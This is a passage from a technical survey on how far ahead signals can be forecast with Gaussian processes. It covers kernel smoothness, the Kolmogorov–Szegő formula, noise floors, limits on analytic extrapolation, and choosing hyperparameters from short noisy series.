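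The comparison slightly favours the smoother kernel, because the same ℓ gives the two kernels different correlations. At a gap of ℓ, the correlation is 0.48 under Matérn 3/2 and 0.37 under the exponential. Shortening the Matérn length-scale to 0.81ℓ makes these correlations equal, and the Matérn forecast variances at horizons of 0.1ℓ, 0.5ℓ and ℓ become 0.010, 0.36 and 0.80. The exponential variance is still nearly twenty times the Matérn variance at 0.1ℓ, but at ℓ it is only slightly higher, at 0.86. Smoothness therefore mainly improves forecasts at short horizons.

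Forecasting a smooth signal requires estimating its slope from readings, and noise makes this harder. With two noise-free Matérn 3/2 readings 0.1ℓ apart, the variance for the next value is 0.010σ_f². Noise with only 1% of the signal variance raises it to 0.033σ_f², whereas the same noise raises the variance for the exponential kernel only from 0.18σ_f² to 0.19σ_f². The smooth signal is affected more because it typically changes by 0.16σ_f between the two readings, and the noise in their difference has a standard deviation of 0.14σ_f, so the pair gives only a faint indication of direction. Even with this noise, the smooth signal remains much easier to forecast.

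### The one-step error as a geometric mean

The spectral density also gives a general measure of how predictable a series is. Suppose the readings are evenly spaced, and measure frequency ω in radians per step, from −π to π. Scale the spectral density s(ω) so that its average over this range equals the variance of the series. For the best linear forecast from an infinitely long past,

> variance of the series = arithmetic mean of s(ω)
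>
> one-step error variance = geometric mean of s(ω) = exp( (1/2π) ∫ log s(ω) dω )

where the integral runs from −π to π. This is the Kolmogorov–Szegő formula. Babayan and Ginovyan (2023), in *Asymptotic behavior of the prediction error for stationary sequences*, trace it to a result that Gábor Szegő proved in 1920 and Andrey Kolmogorov connected to prediction in 1941. Their version contains an extra factor of 2π because they scale the density differently. For a Gaussian process the best linear forecast is also the best forecast of any kind, so the formula gives the limit for every method.

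The geometric mean of a spectral density equals its arithmetic mean when the density is flat and is smaller otherwise. A flat density is therefore the only case in which a series is unpredictable one step ahead. The more unevenly the variance is spread over frequencies, the smaller the forecast error, and frequencies with almost no variance sharply lower the geometric mean.

White noise has a flat spectral density, equal to its variance at every frequency. The geometric mean of the density is therefore also the variance, and knowing the past does not help with forecasting. Bingham (2012), in *Szegö's theorem and its probabilistic descendants*, uses independent values as the extreme example in which no prediction is possible.

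A first-order autoregression with coefficient φ has an uneven density. With unit variance, the shocks have variance 1 − φ², and

> s(ω) = (1 − φ²) / |1 − φ exp(−iω)|²

When φ is between −1 and 1, the logarithm of the denominator averages to zero over the frequency range, because expanding log(1 − φ exp(−iω)) as a power series gives waves that each complete a whole number of cycles. The average log density is therefore log(1 − φ²), and the one-step error variance is 1 − φ². With φ = 0.905, the density falls from 20 at frequency zero to 0.05 at the highest frequency. Its arithmetic mean is 1 and its geometric mean is 0.18, which matches the error variance for the exponential kernel at h = 0.1ℓ.

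The formula also explains the powers of h in the Matérn table. When readings are close together, most of the frequencies they can resolve lie in the high-frequency tail of the spectral density. Halving Δt doubles the real-time frequency corresponding to each ω, which multiplies the density in the tail by 2^(−2ν − 1). Rescaling to the new step multiplies it by 2, for a total factor of 2^(−2ν). The one-step error therefore falls by a factor of 2 for ν = 1/2, 8 for ν = 3/2 and 32 for ν = 5/2, as in the earlier calculation with slopes.

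### The cost of a short window

The Kolmogorov–Szegő formula assumes an infinite past. With only n readings the error is larger, and Babayan and Ginovyan survey how quickly this excess error disappears as n grows. In Bingham's account, extending the window from n − 1 readings to n multiplies the error variance by 1 − a_n². Here a_n is the partial autocorrelation, the correlation that remains between two readings n steps apart after subtracting from each the value predicted by the readings between them.

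In a first-order autoregression without noise, only a_1 is nonzero, so the latest reading alone gives the smallest possible error. Measurement noise makes older readings useful. In the earlier example, with noise as large as the signal and readings 0.1ℓ apart, the forecast variance for the signal is 0.59σ_f² with one reading, 0.45σ_f² with three and 0.43σ_f² with five. An infinite window also gives 0.43σ_f² to two decimals. Five readings are enough here because the signal is rough and its old values soon lose their relevance.

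Babayan and Ginovyan report a theorem of Ibragimov on the extra mean squared forecast error that comes from having only n readings instead of the whole past. This excess shrinks exponentially in n when the spectral density stays between two positive bounds and its reciprocal is smooth enough. It shrinks much more slowly if the density touches zero at some frequency or grows without limit. Their example is a series whose value is the current shock minus b times the previous one, with shocks of variance 1. For b = 0.5, the excess after five readings is about 0.0002. For b = 1, the density is zero at frequency zero, and the excess falls roughly as 1/n, from 0.17 after five readings to 0.05 after twenty. Differencing a series that was mostly white noise creates this second case and makes a short window less informative.

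The excess also shrinks like 1/n for series with long memory, whose correlations fade so slowly that the spectral density is unbounded at frequency zero. In the standard model of such series, again with shocks of variance 1, the excess is about d²/n, where d measures the strength of the memory and lies between 0 and 1/2. With d = 0.4, the excess after ten readings is only about 0.016, so the loss can be small even when convergence is slow.

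### Why noise sets a floor

If the spectral density is zero over a whole band of frequencies, its geometric mean is zero, and an infinite noise-free past would determine the next value exactly. Babayan and Ginovyan report a theorem of Rosenblatt on how fast the error variance shrinks as the past gets longer. Each extra reading eventually cuts it by a factor of about 40 if all the signal's variance lies in the lowest tenth of the frequency range, and by a factor of 2 if the variance fills the lower half.

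Measurement noise puts an end to this because white noise adds σ_n² to the density at every frequency. Babayan and Ginovyan show that raising the density anywhere can never reduce the error, so the error variance for the next reading is at least σ_n². The forecast of the underlying signal also suffers. Take a signal with unit variance, spread evenly over the lowest tenth of the range, so its density is 10 there and zero elsewhere. Noise with a variance of 0.01 changes the geometric mean from zero to

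> 10.01^0.1 × 0.01^0.9 = 0.020

Part of the forecast error is noise in the next reading, which no forecast can remove, and the rest is error in forecasting the signal. With a noise variance of 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.159, so the error in forecasting the signal is 0.059. These values assume an infinite window, and the error is larger with a short one.

In *Predictors for discrete time processes with energy decay on higher frequencies*, Dokuchaev (2011) studies signals that have some strength in every frequency band, but whose strength fades very quickly towards the highest frequency. Dokuchaev constructs a formula that forecasts them with an error as small as the user chooses, without knowing the exact shape of the spectrum. But choosing a smaller error makes the formula amplify some frequencies more, and the error from noise grows in proportion to this amplification. Autoregressive models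 do not meet this condition on the spectrum, and Dokuchaev says it is unclear in which applications such signals occur. A short, noisy record can hardly establish that a signal meets the condition for these near-perfect forecasts.

### Fitting inside the window and forecasting beyond it

Theorems about how well Gaussian processes learn smooth functions usually concern times between the observations. *Information Rates of Nonparametric Gaussian Process Methods* (van der Vaart and van Zanten, 2011) studies how quickly the fitted curve approaches the true function as n noisy readings fill a fixed interval more densely. If the true function has smoothness β, roughly the number of its derivatives, the best possible error shrinks as n^(−β/(2β + 1)). A Matérn kernel achieves this rate when its smoothness parameter ν equals β.

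| Smoothness β | Typical error shrinks as | Readings needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | n^(−1/4) | 16 times as many |
| 3/2 | n^(−3/8) | 6.3 times as many |
| 5/2 | n^(−5/12) | 5.3 times as many |

For extremely smooth functions under a squared exponential kernel, the error shrinks at a rate close to n^(−1/2), so halving it takes slightly more than four times as many readings. Smoothness therefore helps with fitting too, but only moderately when the readings are noisy.

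When ν differs from β, the rate becomes n^(−min(ν, β)/(2ν + 1)), and assuming too much smoothness slows it more than assuming too little. For a function with β = 5/2, halving the error takes 16 times as many readings with the exponential kernel, instead of 5.3. For a function with β = 1/2, it takes about 4,000 times as many with Matérn 5/2, instead of 16. A squared exponential kernel with a fixed length-scale does even worse on a function of limited smoothness, since its error shrinks only as a power of log n. Van der Vaart and van Zanten call this "disastrous", but add that choosing the length-scale from the data can fix it.

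Smoothness matters much more when the readings have no noise. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) shows that, as the readings get closer together, the variance at a point inside the window shrinks at least as fast as their spacing to the power 2ν for a Matérn kernel, and exponentially for the squared exponential. It also warns against always choosing the smoothest kernel, because the true signal may be rougher than the kernel implies and because closely spaced readings make the matrix calculations numerically unstable.

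These results require readings close to the point being predicted, but a forecast at a fixed horizon h has none closer than h. Filling the window with infinitely many noise-free readings reduces the error inside it to zero, but the forecast variance one length-scale ahead is still 0.86σ_f² under the exponential kernel and 0.67σ_f² under Matérn 3/2. In theory, this remaining error disappears only for infinitely smooth signals. A close fit to the observations is therefore weak evidence that the forecast will be accurate.

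### Fast signals that are easy to forecast

A series that jumps at every step can be as easy to forecast as one that drifts, so fluctuation alone does not make forecasting hard. Reversing the sign of every second value in a first-order autoregression with φ = 0.905 gives an autoregression with φ = −0.905, which usually changes sign from one step to the next. The variance of its change per step is 3.81σ_f², compared with 0.19σ_f² for the original and 2σ_f² for white noise. But an analyst can undo the sign changes, forecast the original series and put the signs back, so the forecast variance is the same for both at every horizon. Reversing the signs moves the variance from the lowest frequencies to the highest, and Babayan and Ginovyan list the general property that shifting the whole spectral density along the frequency axis leaves the error unchanged.

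A sine wave with a period of three steps and a random amplitude and phase is a more extreme case. Its values satisfy x_(n+1) = −x_n − x_(n−1), so two noise-free readings determine its whole future. Yet its change per step has a variance of 3σ_f², 1.5 times that of white noise. All its variance is at a single frequency, and such spectral lines add nothing to the one-step error in the Kolmogorov–Szegő formula. Bingham classes sums of such waves with random coefficients as fully predictable processes, since all their randomness lies in the infinitely distant past.

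A signal is easier to forecast when its spectrum is more concentrated. A smooth signal, sampled often enough, is easy to forecast because its variance is concentrated at low frequencies. So is a fast periodic signal, since its variance is concentrated at a few frequencies, whether low or high.

Noise adds little error to the forecast if the analyst knows the period. With twelve readings of the sine wave and a noise variance of 0.1σ_f², the forecast variance for the signal is about 0.016σ_f² at every horizon. If the analyst has to estimate the period from the same readings, the standard formula for the precision of a fitted frequency gives an uncertainty of about 1.3%. This error shifts the forecast wave further out of step with the true one as the horizon grows. Twelve steps past the last reading, it adds roughly 0.2σ_f² to the variance, more than ten times the variance due to uncertainty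 in the amplitude and phase.

Many real signals, such as the tide heights that Roberts and colleagues modelled, combine a cycle with irregular disturbances. A forecast of the tide for the next hour can use both, but a forecast for the next day has to rely almost entirely on the cycle, because the current weather disturbances will have lost nearly all their influence by then.

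## How far ahead can a smooth signal be forecast from a short, noisy window?

Under a Matérn kernel, a forecast one length-scale ahead has a large variance however dense the samples in the window are. But if a signal follows a squared exponential kernel, an exact, continuous record of any length, even a hundredth of a length-scale, determines the signal's whole future. Real signals cannot be forecast this way because the information about the distant future is in the signal's high derivatives, which even slight noise makes impossible to measure.

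### The future as a power series

Put the last reading at time 0 and set σ_f² = 1. Since (s − t)² = s² − 2st + t², the squared exponential kernel is the product of exp(−s²/2ℓ²), exp(st/ℓ²) and exp(−t²/2ℓ²). Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, which is another name for the squared exponential, expand the middle factor as a power series:

> k(s, t) = Σ a_p(s) a_p(t), with a_p(t) = exp(−t²/2ℓ²) (t/ℓ)^p / √(p!)

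where p runs over 0, 1, 2 and so on. A signal with this covariance is the sum of the functions a_p(t), each multiplied by its own independent standard normal number Z_p. At time 0 every function except a_0 is zero, so the signal's value there reveals Z_0. The slope then reveals Z_1, and each further derivative reveals one more number. An exact record of any length contains all the derivatives, so it reveals every Z_p and with them the entire signal.

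If the analyst knows only the value and the first m derivatives, the terms with p > m remain unknown. Their variance at horizon h is

> variance = Σ_{p>m} a_p(h)² = Σ_{p>m} exp(−h²/ℓ²) (h²/ℓ²)^p / p!

The terms of this sum are Poisson probabilities, so the forecast variance is the probability that a Poisson variable with mean h²/ℓ² exceeds m. More generally, Karvonen, Cockayne and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Probabilistic Taylor Expansion with Applications in Filtering and Differential Equations* that, for kernels in power-series form, the variance remaining after observing m derivatives is the tail of the series.

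| Horizon | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 8 | m = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5ℓ | 0.22 | 0.03 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| ℓ | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.02 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| 2ℓ | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.02 | <0.001 |
| 3ℓ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.02 |

Keeping the variance near 0.02 takes 3 derivatives at one length-scale ahead, 8 at two and 15 at three. A Poisson variable with mean h²/ℓ² has standard deviation h/ℓ and rarely exceeds its mean by more than two standard deviations, so the forecast needs about h²/ℓ² + 2h/ℓ derivatives. The horizon therefore grows only like the square root of the number of derivatives, m. A forecast ten length-scales ahead would need about 120 exact derivatives.

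An exact past also determines the future of other very smooth signals. *Predictable Mean-Field Chaos in Random Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yadav, Shaidurov and Kadmon, 2026) uses a classical test for this, the continuous-time counterpart of the Kolmogorov–Szegő formula. The past determines the future if the integral of log s(ω)/(1 + ω²) over all frequencies is minus infinity, where s(ω) is the spectral density. Under the squared exponential kernel, log s(ω) falls like −ω², so the integral diverges. Under a Matérn kernel it falls only like −log ω, so the integral is finite and some uncertainty always remains.

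A spectral density that falls exponentially with frequency also passes the test. Yadav and colleagues find such a spectrum in a chaotic model of randomly connected neurons. They forecast one neuron in a 10,000-neuron network from its own past, without knowing the connections. But the forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of the number of components of the past that the forecaster can resolve, which is even slower than the square root of m.

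Real readings also come at intervals. For n noise-free readings Δt apart, the one-step variance under the squared exponential kernel is the product of the factors 1 − exp(−jΔt²/ℓ²) for j = 1 to n. Some variance remains even with infinitely many past readings: 0.50 if they are ℓ apart, 0.007 if they are ℓ/2 apart and less than 10⁻¹⁰ if they are ℓ/4 apart. Without noise, an analyst with closely spaced readings could forecast almost perfectly.

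### Noise and high derivatives

Differencing the readings gives estimates of the signal's derivatives. The difference between neighbouring readings measures the slope, the difference between two such differences measures the curvature, and so on. Each round combines more measurement errors, so the noise variance is 2 times that of a single reading in the first difference, 6 times in the second, 20 times in the third and 70 times in the fourth. The signal's own differences do not grow in the same way. The table uses readings half a length-scale apart and a noise variance of 0.01σ_f², and gives standard deviations in units of σ_f.

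| Difference | Signal | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Second | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Third | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Fourth | 0.45 | 0.84 |

The first difference is mostly signal, but from the third onwards the noise is larger. Moving the readings closer together shrinks the signal in each difference but not the noise. At a spacing of a quarter of a length-scale, the signal in the second difference falls to 0.11 while the noise stays at 0.24. Closer readings help only if the analyst takes many more of them and averages.

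Karvonen and colleagues also give a formula for derivatives measured with noise. When the noise variance equals the variance of the quantity measured, the measurement removes only half of the matching term in the series. The third difference is close to this case, so in practice such a record supports forecasts based on the value, slope and curvature.

An analyst who ignores the noise will also understate the forecast error. For example, suppose the signal at ℓ/2 is forecast from three readings at times −ℓ, −ℓ/2 and 0. If the readings are exact, the best weights are 0.69, −1.86 and 2.11, similar to the 1, −3 and 3 that extrapolate a parabola exactly, and the forecast variance is 0.046σ_f². The squares of the best weights add up to 8.4, so a noise variance of 0.01σ_f² in each reading adds 0.084σ_f² to the forecast variance. The true variance is then 0.13σ_f², nearly three times the value calculated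 without noise. Including the noise in the formulas gives smaller weights and a variance of 0.10σ_f².

### Error as a fractional power of the noise

Numerical analysts have studied the same problem by assuming that the signal is analytic, rather than drawn from a Gaussian process. A signal is analytic if, near every point, its Taylor series converges to it. Demanet and Townsend, in *Stable Extrapolation of Analytic Functions*, consider a window from −1 to 1 with equally spaced readings, each wrong by at most ε. They extend time to complex numbers and assume that the signal is analytic, with magnitude below some bound Q, inside an ellipse with foci at −1 and 1. The sum of the ellipse's two semi-axes, ρ, measures smoothness, because a larger ρ means that these conditions hold over a wider region.

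Demanet and Townsend forecast the signal by fitting a polynomial of low degree by least squares. When there are enough readings, the error at a time x > 1 is at most a constant times

> Q/(1 − r) × (ε/Q)^α, with r = (x + √(x² − 1))/ρ and α = −log r / log ρ

The power α is 1 at the edge of the window, where the error is proportional to the noise. It falls to 0 at x = (ρ + 1/ρ)/2, where the ellipse crosses the time axis.

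Their example is f(x) = 1/(1 + x²). The function is smooth for all real x, but it is infinite at x = ±i, and the largest ellipse that avoids these two points has ρ = 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41. The error is therefore controlled only up to x = √2 ≈ 1.41. The table uses Q = 1 and omits the constants and the factor 1/(1 − r).

| Time x | Distance past the window, as a share of its length | Power α | Error with 1% noise | Error with 0.01% noise |
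|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1.1 | 5% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1.2 | 10% | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.067 |
| 1.3 | 15% | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| 1.4 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

With 1% noise, the error at x = 1.2 is more than half the function's value there, which is 0.41. Reducing the noise a hundredfold cuts the error by a factor of ten at x = 1.1, but by less than half at x = 1.3. The omitted factor 1/(1 − r), which is already 4.4 at x = 1.2, weakens the guarantee further.

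No method can avoid this loss. Demanet and Townsend construct a function that stays below ε everywhere in the window and then grows as fast as their bound allows. Readings of zero with errors up to ε are consistent with both this function and a signal that is zero forever, so any method must be badly wrong about at least one of them. Grabovsky and Hovsepyan (2019) find the same kind of power law in all the problems of this type that they treat in *Explicit power laws in analytic continuation problems via reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*.

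These are worst-case results. The function 1/(1 + x²) continues smoothly past 1.41, and anyone who knew its formula could forecast it at any distance. The limit applies to someone who knows only the readings, the bound and the region where the signal is analytic.

### What more readings achieve

The bound requires the number of readings to exceed a threshold. In the example with 1% noise, the best polynomial has degree 5, and fitting it stably takes about 110 readings. Taking more readings in the same window does not improve the worst-case error, because a bounded error can be the same in every reading. For example, averaging cannot remove the bias of a sensor that always reads slightly high.

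A short series usually falls below the threshold, and the number of readings then matters more than the noise. For 21 readings, Demanet and Townsend's second bound, again ignoring constants, gives errors of order 0.38 at x = 1.1 and 0.56 at x = 1.2. They don't settle whether another method could do better with so few readings.

If the errors are independent and random, averaging does help. With N readings and a noise standard deviation of s, the fit behaves roughly as if the noise were s/√N. The extrapolation error is a fractional power of the noise, so the gain shrinks quickly with distance. Halving the error takes 2^(2/α) times as many readings:

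- at x = 1.0, 4 times as many
- at x = 1.1, about 16 times
- at x = 1.2, about 110 times
- at x = 1.3, about 18,000 times

Demanet and Townsend conclude that extrapolation under random noise can be arbitrarily accurate in principle but requires a prohibitive number of readings. Karvonen and Oates similarly prove that, with the squared exponential kernel, the forecast variance tends to zero at every horizon as noisy readings fill any interval ever more densely. Their theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it offers no guarantee for a window of realistic size.

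### Digits lost with distance

Trefethen (2020), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, measures the same loss in digits of accuracy. If a function is analytic and bounded inside a large disk and is known to d digits on a smaller disk at the centre, the number of accurate digits falls gradually towards the outer edge. It falls much faster if the function is analytic only in a strip of constant width around the time axis. The strip result assumes that the function is known along a segment across the end of the strip, which includes imaginary times that no one can observe. This is roughly comparable to knowing many of the function's derivatives at a single time.

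The number of correct digits falls by a factor of 10 for every 1.47 half-widths along the strip. A forecast that starts with 16 correct digits has about four after one half-width and less than one after two. The analyst would need to start with 45,000 correct digits to have 3 left after 6.3 half-widths.

The strip is a better model of an ongoing random signal than the disk, because a stationary process is equally irregular at all times. For example, the inverse quadratic kernel, σ_f²/(1 + r²/ℓ²), has an exponentially falling spectral density, and its signals are analytic within ℓ/2 of the time axis. At Trefethen's rate, the number of accurate digits in a forecast of such a signal falls tenfold every 0.73ℓ. A forecast from laboratory measurements with three or four good digits would have no useful information left after about one length-scale.

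Signals under the squared exponential kernel are analytic in the whole complex plane, not just in a strip, so they have no fixed limit like the 1.41 in Demanet and Townsend's example. In *Stable Soft Extrapolation of Entire Functions*, Batenkov, Demanet and Mhaskar study such functions when their size grows no faster than exp(τ|z|) in the complex plane, where τ sets the characteristic rate of change. This class includes band-limited signals. The reachable distance is proportional to log(1/ε)/τ, apart from factors that change more slowly, and they prove that essentially no method reaches further.

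Signals under the squared exponential kernel can grow faster, like the exponential of |z|². For these signals, the results of Batenkov and colleagues imply that the forecast distance grows only like the square root of log(1/ε). Reducing the noise from 1% to 0.01% doubles log(1/ε), so it would extend the forecast distance by about 40%. This agrees with the Poisson formula if the number of usable derivatives grows roughly in proportion to log(1/ε).

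### Stein's objection to the squared exponential kernel

Michael Stein argued in 1999 that few physical processes are as smooth as the squared exponential kernel assumes, and he recommended Matérn kernels instead. Under the squared exponential kernel, an exact continuous record of a short interval determines the entire future, which is implausible for temperature or river flow. But Stein also granted that analysts rarely have such a record. Karvonen and Oates argue that the practical problem is that the predicted variance is too small, even with a modest number of readings.

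Suppose the true signal is a Gaussian process with a Matérn 3/2 kernel of length-scale ℓ, and the analyst knows its current value and slope exactly. The analyst models it with a squared exponential kernel of length-scale ℓ/√3, which gives the slope the correct variance. At h = 0.1ℓ the stated variance is 0.00044σ_f², but the smallest error variance achievable from the value and slope is 0.0054σ_f². The stated variance is at least 12 times too small, and a nominal 95% interval would contain at most about 43% of outcomes. At 0.5ℓ the stated variance is 0.17σ_f² and the smallest achievable error variance is 0.25σ_f². Adding exact higher differences from a dense window makes the stated variance go to zero at every horizon, but the true error variance stays above these limits.

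Karvonen and Oates prove that, given n noise-free readings anywhere in an interval of length L, the posterior variance throughout the interval is less than 2(√2 L/ℓ)^(2n)/n! times σ_f². For L = 2ℓ and 25 readings, this bound is less than 0.005σ_f². Even if all 25 readings lay in the first tenth of a length-scale, the model would still give a near-zero variance for a forecast 1.9ℓ ahead.

Karvonen and Oates argue that estimating the length-scale from the data does not solve the problem. A shorter length-scale slows the fall in variance inside the window, but the variance outside still falls at the same rate. Their argument uses a bound for noise-free readings, so it is less conclusive when the noise is substantial.

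### When the kernel is safe to use

The usual defence of the kernel is that real data contain noise and that it works well in practice. Karvonen and Oates accept much of this, writing that there is ample evidence that the kernel often works and that it is far less dangerous when the model includes noise. The table shows the effect of noise in the earlier example with three readings at −ℓ, −ℓ/2 and 0. It compares the kernel's predictive variances with those of a Matérn 3/2 kernel whose length-scale gives neighbouring readings the same correlation.

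| Noise variance | Squared exponential, h = 0.5ℓ | Matérn 3/2, h = 0.5ℓ | Squared exponential, h = ℓ | Matérn 3/2, h = ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Without noise, the Matérn variance at h = 0.5ℓ is more than three times the squared exponential variance. When the noise variance is a tenth of the signal variance, the two are almost equal, because the noise hides the higher derivatives in which the kernels differ. The defence therefore holds for a few readings with substantial measurement error, and it weakens as the readings become more precise or more numerous.

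The defence does not hold when the noise term is only a numerical aid. With the squared exponential kernel, 8 noise-free readings spread over half a length-scale make the matrix in the forecast formulas too close to singular for ordinary computer arithmetic. Software packages therefore add a small constant, called a nugget, to the diagonal. Karvonen and Oates report defaults of 10⁻⁸ in GPy and 10⁻⁶ in GPyTorch. If σ_f² = 1, these correspond to measurement errors of a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the signal's standard deviation. Such a nugget lets the calculation run but leaves the variance almost as small as before.

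The practical evidence also comes largely from fitting curves inside the range of the data. There, as van der Vaart and van Zanten pointed out, choosing the length-scale from the data can make up for assuming too much smoothness. According to *Adaptation using spatially distributed Gaussian Processes* (2023), the best length-scale for a function of smoothness 3/2 halves when there are sixteen times as many readings. In a forecast, halving the length-scale also halves the distance at which the mean returns to the prior, so the smooth kernel loses some of the long forecasting range that made it attractive.

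## How should the kernel be chosen and fitted when there are few points?

The length-scale governs how soon a forecast returns to the mean and how fast its variance grows, so an error in estimating it distorts both. Maximising the marginal likelihood usually gives a sound estimate from several hundred readings, but with only ten or twenty, very different hyperparameters can fit about equally well. The analyst then has to constrain them by fixing some values, restricting others or learning plausible ranges from similar series.

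### What a short window leaves undetermined

Suppose a noise-free signal has an exponential kernel with ℓ = 10Δt, so neighbouring readings have correlation φ = 0.905. An estimate of φ from n readings has a standard error of roughly √((1 − φ²)/n). The table shows the length-scales that correspond to values of φ one standard error below and above the true value.

| Readings | Standard error of φ | Length-scales within one standard error |
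|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 3.8Δt to infinity |
| 30 | 0.08 | 5.3Δt to 57Δt |
| 100 | 0.04 | 6.8Δt to 19Δt |

The formula is crude for ten readings, but they clearly cannot rule out a signal that never returns to its mean.

The signal variance and the length-scale are also hard to estimate separately. The change in the signal from one reading to the next has variance 2σ_f²(1 − exp(−Δt/ℓ)), which is close to 2σ_f²Δt/ℓ when Δt is much smaller than ℓ. The data therefore determine the ratio σ_f²/ℓ much better than either parameter alone. For example, the variance of this change is 0.19 with σ_f² = 1 and ℓ = 10Δt, and 0.20 with σ_f² = 4 and ℓ = 40Δt. The two forecast variances are 0.18 and 0.20 one step ahead, but 1.0 and 3.5 forty steps ahead, so the variance of a long forecast depends mostly on the analyst's assumptions.

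The noise variance σ_n² is a third unknown. If ℓ is much shorter than Δt, the readings are practically independent and their covariance matrix is (σ_f² + σ_n²)I, so the likelihood depends only on the sum of the two variances. A fit that treats every point as signal, with a curve through all the readings, can therefore have the same likelihood as one that treats every point as noise around a flat line. Both then give the same forecast for a new reading, but the forecast variance for the underlying signal is σ_f² in the first fit and zero in the second.

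A smooth curve with a long length-scale and moderate noise may fit a short series about as well as other combinations of length-scale and noise, and the likelihood can then have several peaks. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) reports that with few data, short and long length-scales are usually both consistent with the observations, and the likelihood falls slowly away from its maximum. According to *Sparse Gaussian Process Hyperparameters* (2022), the likelihood can lack a clear maximum when the data are sparse or the noise is large.

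Settings with nearly the same likelihood can differ greatly in predictive performance, as Kitagawa's ship-roll record shows. With 30 of the 200 readings kept, the likelihood was highest at a length-scale of 1.7 steps and a noise variance of 0.001. Moving to 2.4 steps and 0.006 reduced the likelihood by a factor of only 1.6, yet it raised the joint log score of the 170 held-out readings from −79 to 35. Kitagawa found the better values using the held-out readings, which would not be available in practice, but those values almost exactly match the estimates from the full record.

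### How maximising the likelihood overfits

The complexity penalty in the marginal likelihood protects against overfitting less than its name suggests. If the analyst estimates the overall scale of the covariance matrix C = K + σ_n²I along with the other parameters, setting the derivative with respect to that scale to zero gives yᵀC⁻¹y = n. The data-fit term is then −n/2 for every kernel shape, so the likelihoods of different shapes differ only through the determinant of C. For given variances, the determinant shrinks as the readings become more strongly correlated. A flexible enough kernel can therefore raise the likelihood by finding correlations that happen to suit this one sample.

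*The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2021) reports this behaviour in kernels that contain a neural network. Maximising the marginal likelihood tended to correlate all the data points, even ones that should have been unrelated, and the overfitting could be worse than in an ordinary neural network. The paper considers maximising the marginal likelihood generally reliable when there are few hyperparameters. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) adds that it can also underfit, and that this bias disappears as data accumulate. A short series is at risk of both errors, since even three hyperparameters are many for seven readings.

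### A lower bound on the length-scale

Biologists often measure the activity of thousands of genes at the same few time points, usually fewer than nine. Thousands of fits are too many to check by hand, so Topa and Honkela (2012), in *Gaussian process modelling of multiple short time series*, looked for restrictions that make automatic fitting safer.

One example has 7 noisy readings of sin(x)/x between x = −5 and x = 6, with a noise variance of 0.09. Maximising the likelihood under a squared exponential kernel gave a length-scale of about 0.9, half the spacing between readings, and a noise variance of about 0.005, one-eighteenth of the true value, so the model fitted nearly all the noise as signal.

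Topa and Honkela rule out such fits with an argument about frequencies. Readings Δt apart can only identify frequencies up to 1/(2Δt), called the Nyquist frequency, because faster waves look the same as slower ones at the sampled times. Under the squared exponential kernel, the spectral density is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation 1/(2πℓ). The share of the signal's variance below the Nyquist frequency is therefore

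> erf( πℓ / (√2 Δt) )

where erf is the error function, which gives the probability within a symmetric range of a normal distribution. Requiring this share to be at least 99% gives ℓ ≥ 0.82Δt. For unevenly spaced readings, Topa and Honkela take Δt as the shortest gap, which gives the least restrictive bound.

Standard tables of the Student t distribution give the bound for Matérn kernels without numerical optimisation, because ℓ times the angular frequency follows that distribution with 2ν degrees of freedom.

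| Kernel | Smallest ℓ with 99% of variance below the Nyquist frequency | Correlation of neighbouring readings at that ℓ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 0.82Δt | 0.48 |
| Matérn 5/2 | 1.28Δt | 0.66 |
| Matérn 3/2 | 1.86Δt | 0.76 |
| Exponential | 20.3Δt | 0.95 |

The rule does not work for the exponential kernel, because a rough signal keeps a noticeable share of its variance at high frequencies however densely it is sampled. Ten readings span only 9Δt, so the 99% bound would exclude every length-scale they could reveal. Requiring 90% instead lowers the bound to a more workable 2Δt.

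### The simulation with 5 to 15 points

Topa and Honkela tested the bound on simulated readings of the same function at 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 equally spaced points, with 1,000 noisy data sets at each size. They fitted every data set in four ways: without bounds, with ℓ kept at or above its bound, with the noise variance kept between 0.01 and 0.1, and with both restrictions. In the smallest data sets, practically every unrestricted fit had a length-scale below the bound, and many had a noise variance below 0.0001. Both problems became rarer with more points but did not disappear.

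They then compared each fit with the true function at ten test points. The first table gives the percentage of data sets on which each set-up had the best log score.

| Points | No bounds | Length-scale bounded | Noise bounded | Both bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 28.3 | 68.5 |
| 7 | 3.0 | 8.5 | 34.2 | 54.3 |
| 9 | 9.6 | 11.6 | 44.1 | 34.7 |
| 11 | 10.6 | 14.9 | 37.6 | 36.9 |
| 13 | 11.9 | 13.7 | 39.7 | 34.7 |
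| 15 | 11.6 | 13.0 | 34.6 | 40.8 |

The second table gives the percentage in which each had the smallest mean squared error.

| Points | No bounds | Length-scale bounded | Noise bounded | Both bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.1 | 5.7 | 27.0 | 59.2 |
| 7 | 9.4 | 14.3 | 36.2 | 40.1 |
| 9 | 13.7 | 20.0 | 38.8 | 27.5 |
| 11 | 19.1 | 22.6 | 28.9 | 29.4 |
| 13 | 22.3 | 25.0 | 26.5 | 26.2 |
| 15 | 23.6 | 26.0 | 21.5 | 28.9 |

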